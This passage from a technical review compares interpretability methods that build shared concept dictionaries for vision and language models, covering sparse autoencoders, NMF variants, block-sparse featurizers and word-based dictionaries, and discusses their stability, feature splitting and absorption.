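Real networks have no known dictionary to check against, so the researchers compared runs with different seeds. They used two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, with three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels for each. The average similarity between matched vectors was 0.84 for ConSDL and about 0.71 across six SAE methods. The average correlation between the weights on matched concepts was 0.78 for ConSDL and about 0.57 across the SAE methods. ConSDL's relative gains over the best competitor on each measure were smaller, at 1.9% for the vectors and 13.3% for the weights.

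Reconstruction was about as good as with the other methods, but training is slower because every activation needs its own optimisation. The main comparison doesn't include an archetypal SAE, so it doesn't show which of the two remedies works better.

An ablation confirms that duplicates can inflate consistency scores. For a CLIP dictionary of 12,288 vectors, ConSDL without the similarity penalty scored 0.85 but had 5,564 duplicates. The full method scored 0.78 with one duplicate. When the researchers removed duplicates before matching, the score of the version without the penalty fell, while the full method's stayed high.

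These results weaken the case for ordinary SAEs more than the case for shared dictionaries. But they also mean that a count of classes per concept from a single run is unreliable. It would be safer to train several times and count classes only for vectors that recur. In the CLIP dictionary, about 9,000 of ConSDL's vectors had an average similarity above 0.7 to their matches in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for an SAE with a sparsity penalty. Vectors that recur aren't necessarily shared between classes, though, because a dictionary of class vectors could also recur in every run.

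### One region, several vectors

A concept can be reproducible and still cover only part of what it seems to represent. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) observes that SAEs often divide one region of an image among several vectors. A heat map for "grass" may have holes in the middle of a lawn because other vectors represent those patches.

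They trace this partly to the training objective, which sums a separate loss for each patch. As with the rows in NMF, shuffling the patches leaves the total unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't favour one concept that covers a whole wheel over several that cover scattered pieces. With a fixed limit on active concepts, vectors that mix pieces of different concepts can give a lower reconstruction error than vectors that each represent a single concept.

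Patches aren't independent in practice. Mencattini and colleagues show that a patch's neighbours predict its activation in DINOv2 better than the same number of random patches from the same image. Their Spatial-SAE uses this by splitting each patch's code into two parts, uᵢ = sᵢ + rᵢ. The smooth part s should change little between neighbours, while r captures local details such as edges. For neighbouring patches i and j, the loss includes

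(μ/2) wᵢⱼ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between the patches and μ sets the size of the penalty. If two wheel patches have the smooth codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), this adds μwᵢⱼ to the loss. If both use (1, 0), it adds nothing. A separate term favours differences between the r parts of neighbouring patches and limits their size.

The encoder estimates sᵢ from the neighbours alone, without using patch i. It then encodes whatever the smooth part leaves unexplained as rᵢ.

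In tests with artificial concept maps, the Spatial-SAE detected the known concepts better than the corresponding ordinary SAE in 96% of comparisons, averaged over four kinds of SAE. On DINOv2, the researchers used photographs with hand-labelled regions, found the best single concept for each label, and scored it relative to a linear classifier trained for that label. For TopK SAEs, the score rose from 57.5 with the ordinary version to 65.4 with the spatial one. Ratings of how well each concept's map covered a coherent region also improved, but these came from a language model, not people.

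Reconstruction was worse than with the ordinary SAE, mainly for fine detail. R² was lower by 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that vary quickly. Mencattini and colleagues expect concepts to lie mostly in the slowly varying patterns, but some classes differ only in small markings, which a smoother code could lose.

Classes can still share a fragmented concept. For example, buses and tractors could both use the same fragments of a wheel. But fragmentation spreads the wheel's importance over several entries, which distorts rankings in the same way as near-duplicates. ICE's NMF also codes grid positions independently, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs or to shared dictionaries.

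### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a dictionary replaces one broad concept with several narrower ones. *Beyond SAEs* gives an example from CLIP, where one "beer bottle" vector in an ordinary SAE resembles five ConSDL vectors for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A "golden retriever" vector in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponds to six vectors in a larger one, including ones for fur, tails and puppies. Adding more vectors doesn't always split concepts, since two ordinary SAEs kept almost the same retriever vector at both sizes.

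Splitting a concept hides sharing between classes if each new concept is active in fewer classes. Suppose a wheel concept is equally active in four classes, so its effective number of classes, computed from its entropy, is 4. If it splits into a tyre and a hubcap, both can still be active in all four classes, but if it splits into a bus wheel, a tractor wheel and so on, each new concept is active in only one.

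Absorption is harder to notice because the general concept remains in the dictionary. David Chanin and colleagues described it in language-model SAEs, where a concept for words starting with a certain letter can fail to activate on particular words because a more specific concept for the word also includes the letter's direction.

The same could happen with classes as with parts and whole images in the earlier example. Suppose the wheel direction is (1, 0, 0), the direction for bus-specific features is (0, 1, 0), and every bus activation is (1, 1, 0). A sparsity penalty favours a single vector along (1, 1, 0) over separate wheel and bus vectors. The wheel concept then gets zero weight on buses but still appears for bicycles and tractors, so someone reading the dictionary would conclude that the network uses the concept for those two classes but not for buses.

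A simple check is to compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 0.71 here between the combined bus vector and the wheel. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* proposes a more general test, in which a concept is recoverable if some non-negative combination of the dictionary's vectors reproduces it. A wheel that has split into a tyre and a hubcap passes this test, although one-to-one matching would miss it. But if the dictionary contains only a bus wheel (1, 1, 0) and a tractor wheel (1, 0, 1), no such combination gives (1, 0, 0), because each vector also contains features of its own class. The test should also allow only a few vectors in the combination, since a large dictionary may be able to reproduce almost any direction.

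Absorption and splitting by class both make sharing between classes look rarer than it is. A low number of classes per concept is therefore weak evidence that the network itself treats the classes separately.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some splitting may be unavoidable if a concept is too varied for one vector. For example, a curve can have any orientation, and a single weight on a single vector can't represent both that a curve is present and which way it faces.

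Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), which Johanna Vielhaben and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats a concept as a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of a few vectors. It clusters activations that lie close to the same low-dimensional subspace. Any part of an activation outside the concept subspaces goes into a remainder, so the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the activation. The size of the remainder's contribution to a class score shows how incomplete the concepts are. A 2025 successor, HU-MCD, uses a general-purpose segmentation model to cut images into pieces that people can recognise, and masks the rest of each image inside the network to reduce artefacts.

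Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, apply the idea to large dictionaries. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the concept vectors into blocks of b vectors each. One version works as follows:

1. A linear encoder computes a weight for every vector. Weights can be negative.
2. For each block g, the method computes the length ‖u_g‖ of its b weights.
3. It keeps the K blocks with the largest lengths and sets all other weights to zero.
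4. The decoder adds up the contributions of the remaining blocks.

The length measures how strongly a concept is present, and the individual weights show which form it takes. Unlike the class-level penalty for NMF, this method groups several vectors within one activation.

On artificial data made by adding points from circles, spheres and other known shapes, the best-matching blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution. Single vectors from a TopK SAE explained about 53%. The test favours the block method because the researchers generated the data from the model that the method assumes.

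The comparison on real activations used the number of bits needed to transmit them at a given accuracy. Many of these bits specify which concepts are active. Choosing 32 of 32,768 separate vectors takes about 362 bits. If the same vectors form 8,192 blocks of four, choosing 8 blocks takes only about 89 bits, although the weights must still be sent. On DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the total number of bits was lowest with two to four vectors per block. Even blocks of 16 vectors used only about three dimensions on average.

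Two further experiments suggest that single vectors can split up a concept that the network represents as a whole. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, each neuron or SAE vector that detects curves responds only to a narrow range of orientations, but one block covered all of them, and its weights traced a closed path as the curve turned. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues looked for concepts that track lighting, using 12 computer-generated objects, such as a cow and a teapot, lit by a moving artificial sun. One block's length followed the true brightness for all the objects.

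The lighting block is direct evidence that very different objects can share a concept, although the researchers chose the block because it behaved consistently across those objects. The result also challenges the assumption that each concept has one vector. An SAE that has a separate vector for each form of the concept could make the concept look much less shared.

Blocks can also exaggerate sharing. One DINOv3 block covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, which lie in different parts of it. If both classes use the block, it counts as shared, but the network may still distinguish them clearly within it. We therefore need to compare where each class lies inside a block as well as which blocks it uses. The paper's comparison with class labels instead measures how specific concepts are to a class, and it reports that single blocks detect ImageNet classes better than single SAE vectors.

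### Sums of regions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* goes further and questions whether DINOv2's concepts are directions at all. In its account, a token's activation is a sum of several mixtures:

a = Σ_h Σⱼ α_hj x_hj, with α_hj ≥ 0 and Σⱼ α_hj = 1 for each h

Each h is a group, such as animals, colours or textures, made up of typical examples called archetypes, and x_hj is the vector for archetype j in that group. A patch showing a brown rabbit might lie near "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. The possible mixtures of a group's archetypes fill a bounded region whose corners are archetypes. The set of all points made by adding one point from each region is a Minkowski sum, which is why the paper calls its proposal the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis.

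The motivation for this hypothesis comes from how transformers work. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. If the hypothesis is correct, classes could share a region, such as the one for animals, but occupy different parts of it.

But the regions are not unique either, because reconstruction alone can't determine where each one lies. If we add the same vector t to every animal archetype and subtract it from every colour archetype, all the sums stay the same, because the weights in each group add up to one.

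Some of the evidence for this account comes from the geometry of the 32,000-concept dictionary. Its vectors are more similar to each other than random vectors are, they concentrate in relatively few directions, and some pairs are almost exact opposites, such as those for white and black shirts. However, this dictionary comes from an archetypal SAE, and in the earlier stability results on DINOv2, that method gave much higher coherence and a much lower stable rank than an ordinary TopK SAE. Part of the geometry may therefore come from the constraint on the dictionary rather than from DINOv2.

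The paper also examines which concepts different tasks use. The researchers train a linear layer for each task and score each concept by its average contribution to the task's outputs. Classification uses a broad set of concepts, while segmentation (labelling each region of an image) and depth estimation use narrower sets, often with little overlap. The 50 most important concepts for segmentation all follow the edges of objects. Those for depth respond mainly to perspective lines, shadows or changes in texture. The researchers acknowledge that classification may use a broader set partly because it has many more outputs.

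Classes within a task may share concepts even if different tasks use different ones. The edge concepts suggest such sharing, since they mark the outlines of animals' ears, towers and sea urchins. Sharing is harder to judge for classification, where the top three concepts for rabbits, foxes and cats each include one that is active everywhere except on the animal, but disappears when the researchers remove the animal. Its heat map could easily be mistaken for that of a background concept shared by many classes, so deciding what such an entry represents requires changing the image as well as looking at where the concept is active.

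## How are shared dictionaries built for language and vision-language models?

Plain NMF doesn't suit most language and vision-language models, because their transformer layers usually have negative activations. Some researchers have therefore relaxed NMF's constraints. Others use the embeddings of words as the dictionary instead of learning one.

### Repairing NMF for negative activations

Suppose a layer with two channels produces the activation (2, −1). Plain NMF can't produce a negative entry, so its closest reconstruction is (2, 0), however many concepts it has.

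How much this matters depends on the layer. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, attribute the negative activations to the GELU function, which many transformers use instead of the rectifier. GELU's negative outputs are small, never below about −0.17. But the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, can be strongly negative in any channel.

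Chris Ding, Tao Li and Michael Jordan proposed two variants of NMF that can handle such data. The first, semi-NMF, requires only the codes to be non-negative:

A ≈ UVᵀ, with U ≥ 0

With the concept vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the activation (2, −1) has the exact code (0.5, 1.5). The drawback is that concepts can again cancel each other, as in PCA. In the second channel, the first concept adds 0.5 and the second subtracts 1.5.

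Semi-NMF also determines the dictionary less tightly than NMF does. Since the concept vectors can have any sign, we can replace v₁ with v₁ − v₂ and add each activation's first weight to its second:

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = u₁(v₁ − v₂) + (u₁ + u₂)v₂

An activation that used only v₁ now uses both concepts, and the error hasn't changed. Plain NMF allows this step only if v₁ − v₂ has no negative entries. Semi-NMF therefore has even less protection against dense codes unless one adds a sparsity constraint.

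The second variant, convex NMF, keeps the codes non-negative and makes every concept vector a weighted average of activations, the same constraint as in archetypal SAEs. A concept vector can therefore be negative in a channel only if some of the activations are negative in that channel.

Kowal and colleagues applied convex NMF to video transformers. They divided each video into "tubelets", connected regions that can extend over several frames, and averaged the activations within each one. The averages from all the videos formed the activation matrix. (Their printed formula averages channels instead of tubelets, probably because it keeps the original notation, in which each data point is a column.) In a model that tracks hidden objects, early layers had concepts for position, middle layers for containers and collisions, and late layers for objects that had disappeared from view.

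To rank these concepts, Kowal and colleagues masked many randomly chosen concepts at once, repeated this thousands of times, and scored each concept by the average loss of performance in the runs where it was masked. Masking one concept at a time had little effect because transformers' attention layers are robust to small changes. This resembles the earlier example in which either of two wheel vectors could replace the other.

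Convex NMF's constraint also makes reconstruction less accurate, and in the earlier DINOv2 comparison the method did worse on this than semi-NMF.

### A separate dictionary for each word

In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) applied semi-NMF to image-captioning models. These models turn an image into visual tokens, which a language model processes before generating the caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

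To study the token "dog", they collect images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain the word. For each image, they record the residual stream at the position where the model first predicts "dog". This gives 3,693 activations with 4,096 entries each. They then use semi-NMF, with a penalty on the sum of the weights, to find 20 concepts.

People can interpret each concept by looking at the images with the largest weights, or by passing the concept vector through the language model's output layer and reading off the most probable words. The concepts for "dog" separated the animal from hot dogs and included black dogs, long-haired dogs, puppies and dogs at play.

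Learning a separate dictionary for each token causes the same problem as learning one for each class. "Cat", "bus" and "train" each get their own 20 concepts. If the dictionary for "cat" has a vector for black fur, nothing links it to the vector for black dogs in the dictionary for "dog". Parekh and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest learning concepts that several tokens share.

They measure overlap only between concepts of the same token. For each pair of concepts, they compute the share of descriptive words the two have in common, then average over all pairs in the dictionary.

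| Token | PCA | Semi-NMF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.004 | 0.086 | 0.501 |
| Bus | 0.002 | 0.177 | 0.487 |
| Train | 0.015 | 0.107 | 0.367 |
| Cat | 0.000 | 0.146 | 0.500 |
| Average of 30 other nouns | 0.050 | 0.156 | 0.452 |

A low score means the concepts for "dog" differ from one another. It doesn't measure whether any of them resemble the concepts for "cat". One could compute the same score across tokens, since the words all come from one vocabulary. This would be a quick way to find concepts that tokens might share, although two different vectors can produce the same words.

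Semi-NMF's main advantage in this study was variety. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well the words for an image's strongest concept matched the image. Semi-NMF scored 0.631 on average over the 30 other nouns, and K-means scored 0.637. PCA scored 0.547, not far above the 0.516 for random words.

Some of the concepts were also less specific than their labels suggest. The researchers labelled about 160 test images by hand and checked those that activated a concept at more than half its maximum. The label was correct for all of these images for "hot dog" and 93.3% for "black dog", but only half for "bulldog", because that concept also responded to toy dogs.

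### Different concepts, shared neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, fit one dictionary to a whole set of texts. They factorise the activations inside a transformer layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. It computes an activation aᵢ for each of its neurons, and its output is

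a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

where wᵢ is a fixed output vector for neuron i. A concept vector in this space is a weighted group of neurons, and the same formula gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream. Each concept is therefore tied to particular parts of the network.

The method alternates between a least-squares update of the concept vectors and a multiplicative update of the codes. It also applies a winner-take-all step, which keeps the largest 1% of entries in each concept vector by absolute value and sets the others to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP, so about 143 entries remain in each vector. For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons, the step keeps 5%.

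This step makes the concept vectors sparse but not the codes, so with k = 100, a token can still use all 100 concepts. Sparse concept vectors do restrict the mixing that semi-NMF allows, because v₁ − v₂ would usually involve more neurons than the limit permits.

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the concepts affect what a model writes by amplifying them one at a time while the model continued the phrase "I think that". They generated eight continuations at each of seven strengths in both directions, for a total of 112 texts per concept. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the texts for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and the researchers kept the best setting.

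On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, semi-NMF's concepts scored higher than those of sparse autoencoders at every layer tested. Semi-NMF's concepts also often matched or beat a supervised method that takes the average activation on sentences about the concept and subtracts the average on neutral sentences.

However, the comparison favours semi-NMF in some ways. Its dictionary came from 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 chosen concepts, while the comparison used 100 random concepts from the published SAEs' much larger dictionaries. The researchers also trained SAEs with 100 concepts on the same sentences as semi-NMF, but these tended to have either overly dense codes or many dead concepts, and they think more tuning would help. The results show that semi-NMF can find useful concepts from very little data, but the largest dictionary had 400 concepts, so it's unclear from these results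 how the method would perform with thousands.

The researchers compared the strongest neurons for GPT-2's concepts of the seven days of the week. All seven concepts shared a core group of neurons, and Saturday and Sunday shared additional ones. The days had little overlap with randomly chosen concepts. Factorising the concept vectors again with a smaller k merged the days into broader concepts, such as the weekend and then days in general.

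The researchers then amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large. Amplifying the core neurons raised the scores for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered 40 of the 42 scores for other days.

The concept vectors for Monday and Tuesday share neurons that measurably affect the output, although the two concepts would seem unrelated if we looked only at which texts use each vector. A low number of classes per concept therefore doesn't rule out shared neurons in the concept vectors. But days of the week are an especially well-defined category, so other related concepts may share fewer neurons.

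### Limiting how often a concept is active

A TopK SAE limits the number of concepts active in each input, but the same concept can still be active in almost every input. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) found that some SAE concepts in language models trained to classify text were active in a very large part of the dataset. These concepts were also strongly correlated with each other.

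ClassifSAE penalises a concept that is active in more than a set share of a batch's sentences. With a limit of 10% and a batch of 100 sentences, a concept can be active in ten sentences without a penalty. If it is active in 14, training adds the four smallest of those activations to the loss. Hoyer's sparseness constraint on the codes similarly applied to each concept's weights across the data.

ClassifSAE uses one dictionary for all classes and one activation per sentence, usually taken at the token just before the label. During training, a small classifier learns to reproduce the language model's predictions from a subset of the concepts. This encourages the SAE to put the task-relevant information in that subset, which serves as the explanation.

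The table shows averages over four datasets for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 20 concepts per method. HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP are earlier methods, and HI-Concept's training rewards concepts that affect predictions. The third column gives the share of predictions that change when a concept is removed from sentences where it is active.

| Method | Predictions preserved by reconstruction | Predictions changed by removal | Average share of sentences in which a concept is active |
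|---|---|---|---|
| ClassifSAE | 96.4% | 17.6% | 10.1% |
| TopK SAE | 88.9% | 16.0% | 41.9% |
| HI-Concept | 98.3% | 7.3% | 61.3% |
| ConceptSHAP | 89.2% | 2.4% | 25.1% |

With 20 concepts, these rates amount to about two active concepts per sentence for ClassifSAE, eight for the TopK SAE and 12 for HI-Concept. ClassifSAE gives much shorter explanations while preserving most predictions. However, HI-Concept's concepts changed more predictions than ClassifSAE's on all six other language models tested.

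Le Bail and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning sentences are when they activate the same concept. ClassifSAE scored best on six of the seven models, and ConceptSHAP scored slightly higher on Llama. But concepts active in few sentences have an advantage on this measure, because a narrow selection is likely to be more uniform than the whole dataset. A concept active in every sentence can score no higher than the dataset's average.

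The limit can also reduce sharing between classes. One of the datasets, AG News, has four equally common topics. A concept active in 10% of its sentences can cover at most 40% of one topic, or 10% of each if it is spread evenly. If all four topics often mention companies, the penalty encourages the SAE to split a general "company" concept into narrower ones, which may each belong to a single topic.

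### Filling the dictionary with words

In CLIP's common space, the embedding of a word can serve as a concept vector for images. SpLiCE, which Usha Bhalla and colleagues published in 2024, fixes the dictionary V to the embeddings of a large vocabulary and solves only for the code. For an image embedding a, it minimises

‖a − Vu‖² + λ Σ uⱼ, with u ≥ 0

Every class then uses the same vector for "wheel", and retraining can't change it. LAD instead uses text to fix the codes and learns the vectors.

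A common dictionary doesn't guarantee that similar images get similar codes, though. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) criticises SpLiCE for fitting each image separately. For example, if "wheel" and "tyre" have nearly the same embedding, a small difference between two photographs can decide which word gets the weight. The codes for buses might then use "wheel" and those for tractors "tyre", which would hide what the two classes share.

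Their method, GRACE, learns a single mapping from images to codes:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the image and every concept in the vocabulary.
2. A small network multiplies each similarity by a number between 0 and 1, which can suppress synonyms and irrelevant concepts.
3. A softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one.
4. The weighted sum of the text embeddings, after a learned rotation, is the reconstruction.

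In GRACE, each reconstruction should be closer to its own image's embedding than to those of other images, and the similarities between reconstructions should match those between the originals. For example, if two original embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their reconstructions should too. The reconstructions don't have to equal the original embeddings.

Another term in the loss favours codes that put most of their weight on a few concepts, and a consistency term favours similar codes for inputs from the same category, such as videos filmed in the same location. The softmax never produces exact zeros, so a GRACE code is sparse only in that a few weights are much larger than the rest. Because kitchen videos often show food, the consistency term could also push a little weight onto "food" when none is visible.

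*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) builds sharing into the dictionary by arranging the concepts in a tree. If an ordinary dictionary contains "cat", the sparsest description of a cat photograph is just "cat", which is as uninformative as using whole images as concepts in the earlier example. Ordinary sparse coding can also select concepts that contradict each other, such as "cat" and "vehicle" for the same photograph.

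In their dictionary, each vector below the top level is the difference between a concept and its parent in the tree. The embedding of "cat" is then the sum of the vectors along a path:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

The path for "dog" starts with the same two vectors, so the two classes share them. Encoding an image means finding the path that best reconstructs it, and its length limits the number of concepts.

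However, a tree allows classes to share concepts only through common ancestors. A bus and a fire engine can share "vehicle", but a wheel is a part of a vehicle, not a broader category, so it has no natural place on the path to either class. The vector that separates "polar bear" from "bear" might represent white fur, but it would have no connection to the vector that separates "arctic fox" from "fox".

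### Sparsity against accuracy

*SCoCCA* learns its dictionary from pairs of images and texts instead of fixing it to text embeddings. It uses canonical correlation analysis to find directions along which the image and text embeddings vary together. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm to match each direction to the average image embedding of one class. The comparison with SpLiCE covers 500 ImageNet classes. In the table, "energy" is the sum of the squared weights.

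| Measure | SpLiCE | SCoCCA | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without training on the classes | 48% | 74% | 75% |
| Hoyer's sparseness index | 0.88 | 0.38 | – |
| Energy from the ten largest concepts | 89% | 30% | – |
| Cosine similarity to the original embedding | 0.58 | 0.99 | – |

SpLiCE's codes are much sparser than SCoCCA's, but SpLiCE loses over a third of CLIP's accuracy. SCoCCA keeps nearly all of that accuracy and works best when about half of its weights are non-zero, which means it uses roughly 250 concepts per image.

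SpLiCE reports an average cosine similarity of 0.58 between embeddings and their reconstructions, and a reconstruction error of 0.35. These figures need some caution because they seem inconsistent. A reconstruction with cosine similarity c leaves at least 1 − c² of the embedding's squared length unexplained, so if none of the similarities is negative, an average of 0.58 implies an average error of at least 0.42. The two figures may come from embeddings with and without the mean subtracted.

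SCoCCA's accuracy also doesn't show that it finds concepts shared between classes. Its 500 concepts correspond to the 500 classes, with names such as "beagle". Removing the concept for an image's own class lowers that class's probability by 0.87, compared with 0.20 for SpLiCE. A large drop is unsurprising if each concept is close to a class average. An image can have weights on several classes' concepts, but these weights don't show which parts or properties the classes have in common.

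| Method | What limits the code | What makes related images consistent | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | Penalty on the weights | Only the common vocabulary | Well below CLIP |
| SCoCCA | Penalty on the weights, with about half still non-zero | Only the common dictionary | Close to CLIP |
| Hierarchical pursuit | Length of one path | Common ancestors | Competitive, and better than other interpretable methods with few training images |
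| GRACE | Preference for concentrated weights | A consistency term in training | Most of the original model's performance |

Only the first two rows come from the same test. Nguyen and colleagues also report better precision and recall in recovering the correct concepts. Peirone and colleagues report gains of 10.6% on ConVisBench, which measures agreement with human perception, and 7.5% on EgoMCQ, a multiple-choice test about first-person videos. Neither set of results shows which method would give the shortest accurate explanation on the same data.

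### Concepts without words

A dictionary made of words can't contain a concept that has no word or whose word is missing from the vocabulary. Some concepts in learned dictionaries, such as DINOv2's concept for everything except the animal, would be hard to include.

If a model relies on such a concept, a word-based method either leaves it in the reconstruction error or spreads it over the closest words. If the method spreads it over words, the explanation can look complete because every entry has a sensible name. Measuring how much the reconstruction error contributes to the prediction, as MCD does, would reveal a concept left in the error but not one spread over words.

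Peirone and colleagues argue that image embeddings can't be fully reconstructed from text, because the two kinds of embedding have different geometries. This holds for sparse codes and for codes with only positive weights, but a dense code with negative weights can reproduce every image embedding exactly if the dictionary contains a full set of linearly independent word vectors. Gong and colleagues' dense codes come close to exact reconstruction. Such codes can represent an unnamed concept, but only as a mixture of hundreds of words that don't describe it.

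A compromise would be to add learned vectors for what the words don't cover, as *Knowing the Unknown* does for its list of attributes. All classes could share these vectors too, but people would have to interpret them from examples, and the vectors might change each time someone retrained the dictionary.
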